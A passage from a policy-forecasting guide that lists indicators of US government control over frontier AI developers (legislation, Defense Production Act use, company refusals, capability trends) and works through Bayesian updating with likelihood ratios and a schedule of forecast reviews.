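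Companies also withhold models for ordinary reasons, so the table requires officials to take part in the decision. Rodriguez reports that when METR investigated Anthropic, the company had three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed its own threshold, and its response is another indicator. According to Rodriguez, it had said only that it was evaluating the implications. If it tightens security as planned, the case for self-regulation gets stronger. If it carries on without doing so, its critics in Congress gain an example.

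For stage 5, refusals matter more than accidents. Besides a refusal by the company, The Cairo Review mentions cloud contracts that block the government's access and employees who revolt against defense work. The clearest sign would be the government using the Defense Production Act in response, though this might come without warning. Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically, so a forecaster should also check that they are in force.

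A budget of $80 million would give the federal testing office, CAISI, about as much money as its British counterpart, but not the power to block models. A law letting it require tests would be much stronger evidence than any budget, and would already count as stage 3.

From January 2027, a committee with a Democratic majority can pass a bill on party lines, which wouldn't show whether the bill could get past a veto. The table therefore requires Republican votes. A Senate vote of 67 or more for any binding duty on frontier developers would be even better evidence. 80,000 Hours thinks some measures might already get 70 to 90 votes, such as requiring companies to prevent the theft of their models before training more powerful ones. The Indian Express lists Trump among those who disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, which is the baseline for judging any change in his position.

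Foreign developments are the hardest to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open research questions how to measure the American lead and which capabilities the government would want to control alone. The table's comparison of cyber tests is a crude substitute for a measure of that lead. It also ignores a commercial effect. According to The Cairo Review, each new federal intervention makes Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers. If many of those customers switched after another restriction like the one on Fable 5, officials might hesitate to impose more.

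### What would lengthen the forecast

Forecasters need to look deliberately for evidence that government control will come later, because bills that die in committee and good news about AI safety rarely make headlines.

A capability plateau would show up in OpenAI's series. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October 2026, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success in seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate will reach 83% in October 2027. A figure below 50% that month would mean that progress had slowed sharply. OpenAI has already changed its method between reports, so figures should be compared only within one edition. A plateau would delay automated research much more than it would delay a cyber incident.

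Tracking public attention requires a poll question that is repeated in the same words. 80,000 Hours reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. If the share who think it is advancing too quickly fell below half, Congress would have less reason to go beyond laws about electricity.

A voluntary system is hard to judge, because a year without incidents could reflect good controls, luck or concealment. The best evidence that it works would be an auditor finding a serious fault and the company delaying a profitable release to fix it. Barnett and Scher say they have seen no credible account of how light regulation could remain stable in the long run. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to armies and economies, and this reason doesn't depend on their support for an international halt. One good year should therefore lower the forecast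 of government control for 2028 more than the forecast for 2031.

Court rulings can have opposite effects on different stages. Anthropic has challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. If Anthropic wins, officials will have less power to punish a supplier that refuses, which makes stage 5 less likely. A ruling that export controls cannot be applied to a model like Fable 5 would weaken the president and might lead Congress to grant the missing power.

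An economic downturn would leave companies less money for large training runs, and legislators would be reluctant to burden a failing industry. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment among the most robust signals of where AI is heading, although their rating covers consistency and independence, not accuracy. But a crash could also lead the state to take ownership for financial rather than safety reasons, as the US government did in 2009 when it took a majority stake in General Motors because the company was failing.

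### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns an indicator into a new probability. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the indicator if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. For example, a forecaster might give the committee vote in the table a 60% chance of happening by the end of July 2027 if the statute will be in force by December 2028, and a 20% chance if it won't, which makes the ratio 3. The odds before the vote are 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.163. The vote would multiply them by 3, to 0.488, which is a probability of 0.488 / 1.488, or about 33%.

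Out of 1,000 possible futures like this one, 140 include the statute, and 84 of those also include the vote. The vote also happens in 172 of the 860 futures without the statute. So only 84 of the 256 futures with a vote, or about 33%, include the statute.

The ratio is itself a guess. A ratio of 2 gives 25%, and a ratio of 5 gives 45%. Past cases can help narrow it. For example, none of the AI bills that cleared a House committee in July 2026 had reached the floor by mid-September, so a committee vote without the condition about Republicans should get a ratio not far above 1.

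### Linked indicators and missing events

Suppose the same power to block models then appears in the House version of the defense bill, and that this is also three times as likely if the statute is coming. Multiplying the odds by 3 twice gives a 59% chance of the statute passing. That is too high, because a committee that has just passed a bill is likely to try to attach it to the defense bill whether or not it has a good chance of becoming law.

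The second ratio has to be conditional on the committee vote having already happened. If the chance of the defense clause is then 75% when the statute is coming and 50% when it isn't, the second ratio is only 1.5, which makes the combined ratio 4.5 and the probability 42%. If the later item were only a newspaper report of the vote, its ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 33%.

Researchers likewise revised their forecasts because of METR's November 2026 report. How much a forecaster should update also depends on what they have already taken into account. After the report, thezvi made only minor updates because he had already made major ones.

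The absence of an expected event is also evidence. In the committee example, the chance of no vote by the end of July is 40% if the statute is coming and 80% if it isn't. If there is no vote by then, this ratio of 0.5 lowers the forecast from 14% to about 7.5%. The forecasts after a vote and after no vote, weighted by the chance of each, average to the original 14%. A forecaster who expects, on average, to have a higher estimate by the end of July should raise it now.

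The forecast also falls as time passes without a law. With the worked example's inputs, the 14% falls to about 10% if no statute is in force at the end of 2027, and to about 5% if none is in force at the end of June 2028. This reduction already accounts for committees that failed to act, so lowering the forecast again for each one would count the same evidence twice.

### When to review the forecast

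| Review | Occasion | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2027 | The new Congress has met, and the president's budget is due | Which bills have returned and with which Republican sponsors; money for CAISSI |
| End of July 2027 | Congress is about to start its August recess | Committee votes; drafts of the defense bill; whether a trigger has come early enough for duties to begin by December 2028 |
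| Early January 2028 | Congress has usually finished the defense bill | Duties in the final text; OpenAI's October figures; whether an outsider has confirmed automated research |
| Early April 2028 | OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher, March 2028, has passed | Whether the system exists, and who outside the company has tested it |
| Early July 2028 | The FRONTIER Act can hardly start incident reporting this year unless the president has signed it | Chance of stage 3 before the deadline |
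| Mid-November 2028 | Voters have chosen a president on November 7 | The winner's written commitments on testing and licensing |
| End of December 2028 | The shorter forecast is due | Which stages the United States has reached; the score for each forecast |
| Late February 2029 | The new president took office on January 20 | Orders signed or revoked; new bills |
| December 2029 | The new Congress has finished its first year | Laws passed, and duties due to begin by December 2031 |

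The review after the presidential election will probably change the longer forecast most. If no statute is in force by then, the example's formula gives a 26% chance of one by December 2031 under a president who opposes binding rules as strongly as Trump does (p = 0.1), and 78% under one who favors them (p = 0.5).

The forecaster should do an extra review within a week of a major incident and another about six weeks later, because initial estimates of who or what caused the incident may be wrong. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack came five weeks after its first account. At every review, the forecaster should record the old probability, the new one and the likelihood ratio behind the change. After several years, those records will show whether a ratio of 3 was accurate for the indicators given it.
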